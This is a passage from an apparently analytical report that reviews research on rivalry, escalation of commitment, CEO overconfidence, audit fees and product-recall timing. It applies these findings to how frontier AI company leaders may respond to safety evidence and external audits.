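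The wording of the emails carried no information about the object's value, so the extra bids it prompted are better evidence of a wish to beat someone. This helps to rule out the explanation that bidders raised their offers because other people's bids suggested the object was worth more than it seemed. A few AI companies with launches planned for the same month face similar conditions. The winner of an auction pays for the excess, but when a company releases a model too early, much of the harm may fall on other people.

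Competitive identity is supposed to last and to concern particular opponents, whereas competitive arousal can arise between strangers and soon passes. Research on rivalry by the psychologist Gavin Kilduff and colleagues is therefore more relevant to competitive identity than studies of arousal are. They compare people facing a rival with people facing an ordinary competitor, so everyone is in a contest and only the relationship differs. In *Driven to Win* (2014), Kilduff examined the results of a running club and found that members ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race.

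In *Going for It on Fourth Down* (2018), To, Kilduff, Ordóñez and Schweitzer found that American football teams took more risks against rivals, for example by trying to keep the ball on their last permitted attempt instead of kicking it away. In a face-to-face laboratory competition, participants facing a rival also took more risks. They were more physiologically aroused and thought more about what they could gain than about what they could lose, which helped explain the effect.

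*Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), by Kilduff, Galinsky, Gallo and Reade, is the most relevant of these studies to whether executives admit that their safety evidence is weak. In its experiments, people facing a rival were more willing to use unethical negotiating tactics and to exaggerate their own performance than people facing another competitor. Players in Italy's top football league also received more yellow and red cards in matches between rival clubs. Kilduff and colleagues attribute these results to people's self-worth depending more on the outcome against a rival and to greater worry about status, which together come close to the definition of competitive identity.

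Researchers cannot assign sports rivalries at random, so louder crowds or stricter referees at matches between rivals may explain some of the results. The experiments avoid that problem, but participants who exaggerate a score risk little and harm hardly anyone. An executive who overstates a safety result risks lawsuits and needs many colleagues to go along with it.

The running times also show that rivalry can improve performance. Whether it makes a company less safe depends on what the leaders are competing over. If two executives each wanted the industry's best safety record, their rivalry might lead them to welcome auditors whom other rivals would refuse.

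### Experts who learn that they were wrong

Jerry Kim and Sanghoon Hoonie Kang studied how experts respond to being told that their judgment was poor, as they might be in a critical audit. According to *Expertise as a Liability*, a summary by Rutgers, where Kim teaches, baseball fans and people who did not follow the game predicted what would happen after a pitch. Experienced investors and college students watched start-up founders present their businesses and estimated the probabilities of a range of investment outcomes. Some participants then received negative feedback.

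Without negative feedback, people who thought of themselves as experts made overly precise predictions less often than those who thought of themselves as novices (16.3% against 22.4% of the time). After negative feedback, the experts did so more often (27.1% against 13.2%). Kim and Kang found related patterns in umpires' calls in 408 professional baseball games and in finance chiefs' forecasts.

They think this happens because criticism threatens an expert's identity. To test this, they had experts write a short paragraph before the task about values that mattered to them, with examples of how they had lived up to those values. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, and it is meant to make people feel secure about themselves so that they have less need to defend a particular judgment. After the exercise, negative feedback produced less overconfidence, and the experts learned from the feedback.

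This is some of the best evidence that a threat to the ego can distort how people judge facts. However, there was no rival, and the threat was to people's identity as experts rather than as competitors. If executives react the same way, a harsh first audit could make them more certain of their own view and so less interested in a second audit. The result also gives auditors a reason to present criticism in ways that preserve the recipient's professional standing, such as by discussing a draft privately before publishing.

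Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017) found in *Pride before the fall* that overconfident people were more likely to escalate when they made investment decisions in public (105 participants), but less likely to escalate when they made them in private (121 participants). Two further experiments, with 108 and 380 participants, reproduced the reversal. An overconfident executive might therefore give up a release date in a closed meeting but defend it once the company had announced it.

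Executives may also be right to expect a penalty for changing course. Umphres (2020) studied 2,754 American adults and found that observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. The preference reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so observers were not simply rewarding boldness. A leader who persists with a doubtful project may therefore be protecting their reputation with investors and staff.

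### Remedies

In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce escalation. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, and judging people on how they reached their decision instead of how it turned out. Under the last method, a board would ask whether the chief executive had weighed the test results properly before releasing a model, even if the release caused no harm.

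A safety framework also sets a target in advance. Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012), in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal*, cite research suggesting that people are less willing to keep funding a failing project after someone has publicly announced a limit on its resources. A public launch date, by contrast, makes stopping harder. Limits in laboratory experiments usually stay fixed, but a company can rewrite its safety framework, and the executive who wants to continue may be the person who approves the change.

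Another remedy is to have someone else make the second decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it, but none for another common recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure. Data on bank lending also suggest that new managers recognise bad loans more readily. The experimental evidence is less clear. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a replication database entry on Staw's study, lists a 2022 replication by Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt on changing who is responsible, and classes its outcome as mixed.

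Whether bringing in a new decision-maker reduces escalation depends largely on who that person is. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In its own experiments, however, people who felt a psychological connection to the first decision-maker, for example because they had taken that person's perspective, put more money into the failing choice they had inherited. A co-founder or a director whom the chief executive recruited may therefore be a poor choice for a second opinion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' argument about preferences leads to a similar conclusion, since a newcomer who always favoured the project has no more reason to stop it than the person who started it.

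Outsiders lack some of these ties. Kathryn Kadous and Lisa Sedor found in 2004 that external consultants could help prevent escalation if they recognised the problems that threatened a project. To recognise such problems, an AI auditor needs access to the model and staff willing to pass on bad news. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* warns that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and can have other harmful effects.

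None of these experiments tested whether the remedies work on someone who wants to beat a particular rival. A new decision-maker has no past choice to defend but may dislike the rival just as much. Self-affirmation might help if the rivalry stems from a fragile sense of self-worth, as Kilduff and colleagues' explanation suggests, but it would do little about a strong commercial reason to stay ahead.

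### From students to chief executives

Roth and colleagues found that sunk costs have a particularly strong effect on young people and students, and a weaker one on older adults. Results from undergraduates may therefore overstate the effect on a chief executive in their fifties. Training in economics did not reliably reduce the effect in their analysis, but they grouped business students with practising managers as people familiar with economic decisions, so this is weak evidence about experienced executives.

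Studies of professionals have found mixed evidence of the sunk-cost effect. Roth and colleagues describe bank employees with economic training who still let sunk costs influence a choice between holidays. But certified accountants and business students made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a property project. A 1990 study by Garland and colleagues found no sunk-cost effect among petroleum geologists, who have long experience of abandoning dry wells. The leaders of frontier AI companies have had far less practice at abandoning a model because it was dangerous.

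Using imaginary money can also affect the results. In one computer game that Roth and colleagues describe, players searched islands for treasure and largely ignored what they had paid to travel there. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people showed the usual sunk-cost effect in a written scenario and the opposite effect when they actually made the investments. Small stakes do not always exaggerate a bias, though. Laboratory experiments leave out the experience of spending ten years building a company or quarrelling in public with the person who would gain from a delay, and both might make conceding harder.

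A more basic difference is the kind of bad news involved. In Staw's task, the failing division loses money, so continuing to fund it is a poor investment as well as a sign of attachment. A model that fails a safety test may still be its company's most capable and profitable. An executive who releases it is not escalating in Staw's sense, because the commercial project is succeeding and the possible harm falls partly on others. Research on escalation fits better when the failing project is the safety work itself, for example when a company keeps paying for a testing method that has repeatedly missed dangerous behaviour.

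A more direct experiment would give experienced managers a profitable product with a worrying test result. Researchers would randomly assign whether a delay helped a stranger or a competitor the manager had earlier named as a rival, keep the lost sales equal, and compare how often managers released the product anyway. They could also offer some managers an outside review before the decision, to see whether they refused it more often when the rival would benefit from a delay.

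## Company data on overconfident chief executives

Chief executives rarely take part in laboratory experiments, so economists look for signs of overconfidence in published company records. These records cover decisions about real money over many years, but they seldom show why an executive acted, and executives are not randomly assigned to companies.

### Stock options held too long

The most common measure of overconfidence uses executives' own stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price until an expiry date, typically ten years away. Suppose a chief executive receives an option on 100,000 shares at $10 each. Five years later, the executive can use it, and the shares trade at $20. Buying at $10 and selling at $20 brings in $1 million before tax. Waiting might bring more, but if the share price falls by 40%, to $12, the gain shrinks by 80%, to $200,000.

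An outside investor could offset that risk by betting against the shares or owning shares in many other companies. The executive is not allowed to sell the option or bet against the shares, and a bad year for them would probably damage the executive's career too. A cautious executive therefore takes the $1 million and spreads it over other investments. An executive who keeps waiting year after year seems to expect more from the company than the market does.

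Malmendier and Tate turned this reasoning into three measures. The first identifies executives who, at least twice, held an option into its fifth year or later even though the share price was more than 67% above the exercise price. In the example, that threshold is $16.70, so the executive who waits at $20 has exceeded it once. The second, called Longholder, identifies executives who kept an option until its final year. The third identifies executives who, early in their time in the data, bought their company's shares in more years than they sold them.

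The 67% line assumes a moderately cautious person with about two-thirds of their wealth in the company. For someone with half their wealth there, the line rises to 100%, or $20 in the example. Researchers can't see an executive's total wealth, so they apply the same line to everyone and check that the results hold when the line is set at other levels.

In data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under overconfident chief executives than under others. The difference was largest, at about 50 cents, among the 20% of companies that depended most on issuing shares. This fits Malmendier and Tate's model, in which overconfident executives are reluctant to issue shares and so delay investment until cash comes in. Kaplan and colleagues describe later work in which Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident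 chief executives were more likely to make mergers that destroyed value, especially mergers into new lines of business.

An executive might also hold options because of good private information. Waiting should then be profitable, but on average it was not. Executives who held options past the 67% threshold beat the main American share index only 46% of the time, and the link with investment was just as strong among those who had lost money by waiting. Laziness is also an unlikely explanation, since more than two-thirds of the Longholders had made other trades in their portfolios in the two years before the options' final year.

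### Overconfident or less able

Kaplan and colleagues tested the Longholder measure against interviewers' assessments of the same people. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, for about four hours each, and graded them on 30 characteristics. Of these candidates, 67 led a public company at some point, and nine of the 67 were Longholders.

The nine scored lower than the others on ten characteristics, including listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill, organisation and keeping commitments. For organisation, they averaged 3.2 out of a possible 4, against 3.6 for the others. One would expect overconfident people to score low on listening and openness to criticism, but other results fit less well. In an earlier version of the study, Kaplan and colleagues expected overconfident executives to be calmer under pressure and quicker to act,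 but the Longholders scored lower on both.

The low marks across so many characteristics suggest that Longholders may be less able executives. They also scored lower on the first factor in a statistical summary of the grades, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as general ability. A less able executive might hold an option too long because they misjudge when to exercise it. They might also treat whatever cash comes in as the budget, which would produce the link between cash and investment without any overconfidence.

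Kaplan and colleagues therefore compared the two explanations. Investment followed cash flow more closely under less able executives, and also under Longholders. The Longholder result remained when they accounted for ability, so the measure seems to capture something besides weak ability, though that conclusion rests on nine people. The study also tested 28 characteristics separately, and chance alone would produce about three differences at its loosest statistical threshold. It found ten, which is hard to attribute to chance, but any one of them could be a fluke, including the low ratings for openness to criticism that matter most for audits.

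The option measure is also a poor guide to overprecision, the form of overconfidence that made an audit nearly worthless to a leader in the formal model. Malmendier and Tate note that executives who are too sure of their forecasts would expect the share price to vary less, which makes an option less attractive to keep. Evidence is mixed on whether overprecision accompanies the kind of overconfidence that options do measure. *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (Hribar and Yang, 2016) found that executives who looked overconfident by their options or press coverage made more frequent, more optimistic and more precise earnings forecasts. In Kaplan and colleagues' much smaller sample, precise forecasts had no consistent relation to the executives' characteristics, while optimistic forecasts, like holding options, were associated with lower ability.

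Surveys can measure overprecision directly. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, reports the ten-year survey in which finance chiefs made more than 13,300 stock market forecasts, with ranges that proved far too narrow. Executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies. Finance chiefs lowered the bottom of their ranges in uncertain times, but not by enough, and their ranges were least accurate in those periods.

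### Learning from forecasting errors

A chief executive who starts out overconfident may do little harm if they correct themselves when proved wrong. Chen, Crossland and Luo tested this in 2015 using earnings forecasts, which companies publish voluntarily and which can later be checked against actual results. Their study covered more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. Chen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?* that they measured overconfidence by how the press portrayed the executive, whether the executive held stock options too long, and the executive's recent successes.

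Chen found that the more overconfident executives were, the less their earnings forecasts improved after errors. Chen describes the difference as significant but doesn't give its size. It was greater for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year, which Chen attributes to executives having more outside events to blame when the wait is longer. Executives may have even more room for excuses when a safety claim about an AI model proves wrong, because harm can appear months after release and a user, a customer or another company's software may have contributed to it.

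Overconfident executives were more likely than less confident ones to keep issuing forecasts after a large error. So if a company keeps publishing safety assessments after an embarrassing mistake, that isn't necessarily a sign of its leader's humility, and a company that stops may have a leader who took the mistake seriously. Outsiders need to check the accuracy of the next assessment to judge whether the leader has learned.

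Repeated errors can also be deliberate. Ryu, Baginski and colleagues (2022) found that managers' forecasts repeatedly gave too little weight to recent earnings surprises in ways that made the managers look more able, mainly where outsiders would struggle to notice. The magazine CFO reports a study by Mathew Hayward and Markus Fitza in which managers narrowed their forecast ranges after setbacks. When investors reacted badly to a merger, the range shrank by about four cents a share, or half its usual width. Hayward and Fitza attribute this to a wish to appear in control. Chen, Crossland and Luo's result is harder to explain this way, because the executives who learned least were those who appeared overconfident on other evidence. But that evidence included press portraits, which partly reflect how an executive wants to appear, so the two explanations may overlap.

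Share prices are another kind of outside opinion. Banerjee, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Managerial Overconfidence and Market Feedback Effects*, found that overconfident chief executives adjusted their investment less when their company's share price moved. They might also respond less to an auditor's opinion, although, unlike a share price, it can come with reasons based on an examination of a model.

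### Poor results and failing companies

In *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*, Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020) studied how chief executives respond to overall company results. They compared the profitability of 847 American manufacturers from 1992 to 2014 with targets based on each company's own past and its industry. Companies that miss such a target usually take more risk to catch up. Those with overconfident chief executives increased risk less, apparently because the executives thought the existing plan would still work. These companies also cut risk more after good results.

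The effects were small. Risk-taking (investment and long-term debt relative to sales) fell by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation change in the combination of overconfidence and poor results. Schumacher and colleagues also predicted that the pattern would reverse near bankruptcy, where overconfident leaders would keep taking risks while others tried to survive. Their data barely support this. They had only 326 observations of companies near bankruptcy, and neither measure of overconfidence gave a significant result (p = 0.36 and 0.67). The estimates also have the same sign as those for the whole sample.

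At an AI company, an overconfident leader's weak response to bad news could be dangerous or helpful, depending on the news. If the company's model fails a safety test, the leader may keep to a release plan that another leader would change. But if a rival has moved ahead, the overconfident leader may see less need to cut precautions to catch up.

Responsibility for the original plan also seems to matter. In *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues (2023) examined 240 serious declines at established American companies between 1992 and 2016. Companies recovered less well if the chief executive who had led them into decline was overconfident, especially if that person also chaired the board. Replacing such a leader helped, and an overconfident successor hired during the decline improved the recovery.

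Kowalzick and colleagues think that overconfident leaders blame their own failures on bad luck or play them down. A successor can admit the failure because someone else caused it, and then needs confidence to make large changes. This supports the idea from the escalation experiments that a new person should make the second decision, and it suggests that this person need not be modest. However, these successors came in to reverse a decline. A successor hired to speed up a profitable AI company would have much less reason to question its safety work.

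Colleagues can make a chief executive's overconfidence worse. *Set up for a Fall* uses a survey of American chief executives, other senior managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. Chief executives whose colleagues flattered and agreed with them more were less likely to change strategy after poor results, and the flattery may eventually have made them more likely to be dismissed. Overconfidence may therefore depend partly on what colleagues are willing to say, even if it looks like a fixed trait of the leader.

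### The case for confident leaders

In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfidence is useful because it offsets a chief executive's caution, but it can be useful in other ways too. In a 2012 study that Kaplan and colleagues cite, David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh linked overconfident chief executives to more innovation, and found that their companies had higher profitability and share returns. According to Kowalzick and colleagues, the same study found that returns from overconfident chief executives' innovation projects varied more. However, Kaplan and colleagues' interviewers rated Longholders as less creative than other chief executives. Both results could be right if overconfident leaders fund other people's risky ideas instead of having better ideas themselves.

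Companies also seem to prefer overconfident people as chief executives, as the same model predicts. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) began with 3,188 appointments of internal candidates between 1994 and 2011. It found that overconfident senior managers were more likely than their colleagues to become chief executive. The data cover their behaviour before promotion, so the top job alone can't have made them overconfident.

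On average, choosing an overconfident candidate neither raised nor lowered a company's market value relative to its assets. Companies' assets and patents grew faster under overconfident leaders. Large, low-risk companies gained value relative to their assets, but younger and riskier companies did not gain significantly. Most frontier AI companies are more like the younger, riskier group, so these results are weak support for choosing a very confident leader to run one. Boards with busy or well-protected directors promoted overconfident candidates more often, which suggests that some boards chose them through inattention.

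All these gains went to shareholders. A study of market value leaves out harm to people who own no shares, and they could suffer most of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

### What the correlations leave open

Studies disagree widely about how common overconfidence is, because they draw the line in different places.

| Study | Sign of overconfidence | Share of executives |
|---|---|---|
| Malmendier and Tate | Kept an option until its final year | 13% |
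| Malmendier and Tate | Twice kept options more than 67% above their price | 51% |
| Malmendier and Tate | Bought company shares in more years than they sold | 61% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Kept an option at least 40% above its price until its final year | 13% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Kept a usable option at least 67% above its price | 37% |
| Schumacher and colleagues | Kept such an option at least once in the first three years | 64% of yearly observations |

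The samples differ, but such a large range means that these studies label executives "overconfident" relative to others in the same data. The label doesn't show that a particular person's beliefs are wrong. The option measures can also miss overconfident leaders of failing companies, because an executive has little profit to pass up if the share price never rises far above the option's exercise price.

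It is harder to separate the effect of chief executives from that of the companies that choose them. A board that wants to expand may pick a confident chief executive, in which case the company would have expanded under anyone. Malmendier and Tate partly addressed this by comparing different chief executives of the same company. In that comparison, overconfident chief executives' extra investment per dollar of cash flow fell from about 24 cents to 13, so differences between companies may explain roughly half of it. The rest was not statistically reliable under their strictest test. Schumacher and colleagues found that press-based scores for 33 executives who moved between companies were similar in both jobs (a correlation of 0.77). This suggests a personal trait, though the scores could also reflect reputations from the earlier jobs. They suggest that comparing companies before and after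 a chief executive unexpectedly dies or falls ill would be a cleaner test.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, found that overconfident chief executives cut investment and risk after a 2002 American law tightened oversight of companies. This suggests that a company's behaviour depends on outside rules as well as its chief executive's confidence.

None of these studies measured competitive identity. Holding options for ten years shows an executive's faith in the company, but it does not show how they would feel if a particular rival overtook it. The studies also did not observe any decisions to pause for safety or to refuse an inspection.

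### Applying the measures to AI leaders

The option measure works for an executive who holds options with a fixed price and expiry date, can sell the shares freely, and would reduce their own risk by selling. It does not apply to an executive with no shares or options, who has no decision to make about when to sell. Researchers also need a market price and several years of public filings. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 2026, so its executives have no long record of selling or waiting at a public price.

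Founders also keep shares for the votes. Musk or Zuckerberg could expect the share price to fall and still refuse to sell, to keep control of the company. The special share through which Anthropic's founders vote carries no claim on profits, so keeping it is no evidence of the profits they expect. Pichai, a hired chief executive at a company that has long been publicly traded, is closer to the executives Malmendier and Tate studied, if he holds options and not just shares granted outright.

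Press coverage is easier to obtain. Schumacher and colleagues counted articles with words such as "confident" or "cautious" within ten words of an executive's name. But an AI executive may sound alarmed about the technology and confident in the company's precautions in the same interview, and a word count would not separate the two.

Chen, Crossland and Luo's method would transfer better to AI companies because it compares forecasts with results. Before each outside test of a model, a company's leaders could write down how many serious faults they expect the testers to find, with a range they are 80% sure of. If the testers regularly found more faults than expected, the leaders would be overestimating their safety work. If the results fell outside the ranges much more than 20% of the time, the leaders would be too sure of their judgment. Researchers could also see whether the forecasts improved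 after errors. Each company releases only a few major models a year, so researchers would need several years of forecasts to distinguish a leader's habits from bad luck.

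## Company data on audits and product recalls

Every listed American company must hire an outside auditor to examine its accounts, and one that has sold a dangerous product may have to recall it. Of the events researchers have measured, these are the closest to a frontier AI company accepting an external audit or admitting that a model may be unsafe.

### Two readings of an audit fee

An audit fee covers the auditor's work and the risk that investors will sue the auditor if the accounts prove wrong. Overconfident managers could lower or raise the fee. They may buy less of the auditor's time because they see little need for an audit or want to avoid close questions. But the auditor may consider them a risk and charge more, either for extra checks or as insurance against a lawsuit.

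An audit bill can fall even when the auditor considers the client riskier. Suppose an auditor charges $1.8 million for 10,000 hours of work and $200,000 for the risk of a lawsuit. A new chief executive negotiates the work down to 8,000 hours, which cuts that charge to $1.44 million. The auditor, now more worried about a lawsuit, doubles the charge for risk to $400,000. The total bill falls from $2 million to $1.84 million.

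Duellman, Hurwitz and Sun (2015), in *Managerial overconfidence and audit fees*, found that companies with overconfident managers paid lower audit fees when they lacked a strong audit committee, the group of directors that supervises the auditor. Overconfident managers were also less likely to use an auditor who specialised in their industry. Both results fit the demand-side reading, that these managers wanted less auditing, but they don't show whether the managers trusted their accounts or wanted to hide something. Kusharyanti and Kusuma (2020), in *Overconfident management and the audit fee demand-side perspective*, also found lower fees at companies with overconfident managers.

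Mitra, Jaggi and Al-Hayale (2019), in *Managerial overconfidence, ability, firm-governance and audit fees*, found that companies with overconfident managers paid higher audit fees. They used 12,942 yearly observations of 2,515 American companies from 2003 to 2011, and identified overconfidence from stock options and heavy investment. Among companies whose managers had below-median ability, those with overconfident managers paid about 4 to 5% more. Among companies with more able managers, the difference disappeared. This supports the supply-side reading, since an auditor has less to fear from a confident manager whose estimates are sound. Heavy investment could also raise fees by giving an auditor more to check, though the study adjusted for company size and growth.

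Companies with overconfident managers paid about 9.3% more for audits, or roughly $182,000 on an average fee, when they had stronger boards. The boards that scored well had more outside directors, met more often or had a chair other than the chief executive, among other things. Mitra and colleagues conclude from the higher fees that these directors demanded more thorough audits. Fees could instead have fallen if strong boards had made the accounts less risky to audit. Audit committees had a weaker effect than whole boards, perhaps because a 2002 law had made the committees more alike.

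*Counterparty Responses to Managerial Overconfidence* (Hribar, Kim and colleagues, 2013) used press portraits to gauge the overconfidence of 974 chief executives of large American companies, and also found higher audit fees under the more overconfident ones. Fees rose when a company replaced its chief executive with a more overconfident one. Permanent differences between companies cannot explain that increase, but a new leader often brings a new strategy, which may itself need more auditing.

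The studies differ on the average fee, but the two that examined oversight have consistent results. Duellman and colleagues found lower fees where the audit committee was weak, and Mitra and colleagues found higher fees where the board was strong. An overconfident manager seems to get a lighter audit mainly when the directors' oversight is weak.

An AI company's spending on outside evaluation would be just as hard to interpret. A small contract could mean that management restricted the evaluators, or that the model was simple to test. It would be more useful to know what the evaluators were allowed to examine and whether management or the board set those limits.

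### Auditors who deliver bad news

An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year adds a going-concern warning to the audit report. In the year to May 2021, 18.8% of listed companies received one, according to a George Mason University article about research by Mindy Kim, an accounting professor there.

*Effects of managerial overconfidence and ability on going-concern decisions and auditor turnover* (Kim, 2021) examined financially troubled companies between 2005 and 2013. Auditors gave more warnings to companies whose managers appeared overconfident, but only if those managers also scored low on ability. The study also examined whether the companies later dismissed the auditor.

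According to the paper's abstract, companies with seemingly overconfident managers were more likely to do so. But according to the university's article, the difference across all overconfident managers was not statistically significant. It was most pronounced where the chief executive or finance chief had served longer than the average member of the audit committee. The study is therefore weak evidence that overconfident leaders generally punish auditors for bad news, and somewhat better evidence that they do so when the directors above them have less power.

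Companies change auditors for other reasons, and one in financial trouble may want a cheaper firm. The data also omit any warning that an auditor held back for fear of losing the client. If overconfident managers are more intimidating, dismissal counts would miss their most effective threats, because the auditors would stay silent and keep the client.

By the time a company dismisses an auditor for a published warning, investors have already read it. But an AI company whose contract lets it block or edit an evaluator's report could suppress a bad finding without dismissing anyone, and records of evaluator turnover would show nothing unusual.

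### Losses recorded late

Accountants call a company's reporting conservative when it records probable losses promptly but waits for firmer evidence before recording gains. Suppose a company paid $10 million for goods it now expects to sell for $6 million. Under conservative accounting, it records the $4 million loss at once. If the goods had instead risen in value to $14 million, it would not record the gain until it sold them. A manager who expects prices to recover will see less reason to record the loss.

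Ahmed and Duellman (2012), in *Managerial Overconfidence and Accounting Conservatism*, tested this with 14,641 yearly observations of large and medium-sized American companies from 1993 to 2009. They used four measures of overconfidence and four of conservatism, and in all sixteen combinations the more overconfident executives had less conservative accounts. Overconfident executives might have chosen companies that already reported this way, so Ahmed and Duellman also examined changes of chief executive. Conservatism fell when the new chief executive was more overconfident than the old one.

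Recording a loss on a doubtful asset is the closest parallel in company accounts to admitting that safety evidence is weak. A finance department has to decide when the asset has become a loss, and a safety team has to decide when a troubling test result belongs in the published report. In both cases an optimist can honestly ask for more time. Hribar and colleagues describe research on how this optimism can lead to fraud. An executive who thinks a shortfall is temporary overstates the figures a little and expects later profits to cover the gap. If the profits do not come, the executive has to overstate the figures further, and some eventually commit fraud.

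Ahmed and Duellman found that stronger oversight did not weaken the link between overconfidence and slow recognition of losses. This held for all four of their measures: the share of outside directors, those directors' shareholdings, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much of the company large investors owned. They suggest that directors and investors may value overconfident managers and accept the accounting that comes with them. Strong boards may therefore pay for a more thorough audit without making the company quicker to admit losses, though the audit-fee studies covered different companies and years.

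*CFO overconfidence and conditional accounting conservatism* (Qiao, Adegbite and Nguyen, 2024) found that overconfident finance chiefs, who prepare the accounts, also made them less conservative, and more so when they had more power inside the company. But it also found that share prices then contained more information about future earnings, so less conservative accounts are not always misleading. Likewise, a safety report that described every uncertain result as a danger would be no more accurate than one that left some out.

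Reporting rules that stop executives from choosing when to disclose bad news may work better than general oversight. *Does accounting conservatism mitigate the shortcomings of CEO overconfidence?* (2017) observes that overconfident chief executives are more willing to begin experimental projects but tend to respond late when one goes badly. Conservative accounting brings the bad news to directors and other gatekeepers sooner. Consistent with this, companies that had both an overconfident chief executive and conservative accounts performed better. An AI company could copy this by requiring staff to report every failed safety test to the board within a fixed number of days, whether or not the chief executive considers it serious.

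### Waiting to recall a medical device

Makers of medical devices sometimes learn that a product is defective long before they recall it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidelines, but the company usually starts the recall. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) measured this delay for 2,144 recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015.

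Medical device companies took longer to start recalls when their chief executives owned more of the shares. A 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned was associated with a 26-day delay, according to Gies College of Business' *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* (2023), an article from the university of one of the researchers, Ujjal Mukherjee. For comparison, companies that make FDA-regulated medical products take about 90 days on average to start a recall after learning of a defect. Larger shareholdings slowed recalls most when the defects were severe.

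Delaying a recall by another three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in the share price that followed, except when the defect was minor. An executive with many shares therefore lost more by waiting, which suggests that those who waited had misjudged the risk. But the data include only defects that ended in a recall, so the study could not count cases where a company waited and the problem never became public. In those cases, the delay may have saved the company a great deal of money. Waiting might therefore be a reasonable gamble for shareholders even if it is a bad one for patients.

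Share ownership is also an ambiguous sign of personality. A large stake can reflect faith in the company, but an executive who holds one also loses more money when the share price drops. Darby and colleagues checked for reverse causation and compared otherwise similar recalls, but these checks cannot separate an executive's optimism from financial self-interest.

Daniel Gass and two co-authors measured personality more directly in *The Role of Personality in Product Recalls* (2023). They analysed 1,573 recalls under 110 chief executives of healthcare companies and found that the more neurotic executives recalled products sooner. The effect was stronger when the executive had recently had bad press. The researchers argue that neurotic executives are more alert to threats and want to avoid the disapproval that a late recall would bring.

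In the laboratory, an audience made overconfident people more likely to stick with a failing investment. Fear of public criticism had the opposite effect on these executives, perhaps because they expected the defect to become public anyway. Publicity may therefore make an AI executive more likely to admit a fault that outsiders could soon discover, and less likely to admit one when only the company can see the evidence.

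### Who takes the blame

*CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) examines how recalls vary over a chief executive's tenure, using data on 125 listed companies, 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls from 1992 to 2016. Recalls were 77% more likely in a chief executive's first three years than later, according to an Indiana University article on the research, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021).

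Mayo and colleagues think that new leaders can blame their predecessors, while longer-serving leaders expect to be blamed themselves. The pattern was stronger when the previous leader had left with a damaged reputation. New leaders may also find old faults because they review the products with fresh eyes, or they may have inherited more defects. Mayo said the data cannot show whether executives consciously avoid recalls.

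Executives have good reason to expect blame for recalls. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* found that companies were more likely to replace their chief executives after recalls, especially when the company had acted early and offered extensive remedies. If directors punish prompt admissions more than slow ones, even executives who don't care about beating rivals will learn to wait. A board that wants an honest account of a model's weaknesses may therefore need to protect the executive who gives it.

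If the blame explanation is right, a new chief executive of an AI company should be more willing to admit faults in models that a predecessor released than in later ones. Founders who still run their companies have no predecessor to blame. Mayo's example of the problem was the exercise-equipment company Peloton, which hesitated to recall its treadmills while its co-founder John Foley was chief executive.

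### Pay, founders and aggressive competition

Other researchers use recalls as a sign that a company made a dangerous product in the first place. *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (Wowak, 2015) describes a study by Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives at FDA-regulated companies from 2004 to 2011. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay as stock options over two years tended to have more recalls in the following year.

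Stock options pay off when the share price rises but cost the holder nothing when it falls, so they can encourage risky shortcuts. The link was strongest among chief executives who were new to the job, and Wowak describes founders as "more or less immune" to it. He attributes this to founders caring more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a summary of the paper, reports only that the effect was weaker among founders than among other chief executives.

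Option pay was less strongly linked to recalls when a founder was in charge, but this does not mean that founders make safer products. A founder who owns a large part of the company may hardly notice another grant of options, and if Darby and colleagues' finding applies to founders, the same large stake could slow a recall. For founder-led AI companies, the option-pay result suggests only that changing how the founder is paid would do little to make the products safer.

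A study of 395 listed American companies from 2006 to 2010 comes closer to measuring competitive identity, because it includes how aggressively each company competed. Researchers scored chief executives' narcissism by how prominent their photographs were in annual reports, how often they appeared in press releases, and how much more they received than their colleagues in cash and in other pay. In an earlier check on 40 chief executives, such scores agreed closely with securities analysts' ratings (a correlation of 0.82).

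Companies with more narcissistic leaders launched more new products, and a larger share of them were radical innovations. These companies also had more product-harm crises, in which a defective product endangers customers. They competed more aggressively, which partly explained both patterns. The link between narcissism and crises was weaker where the marketing department had more power in senior management, apparently because those companies paid more attention to customers.

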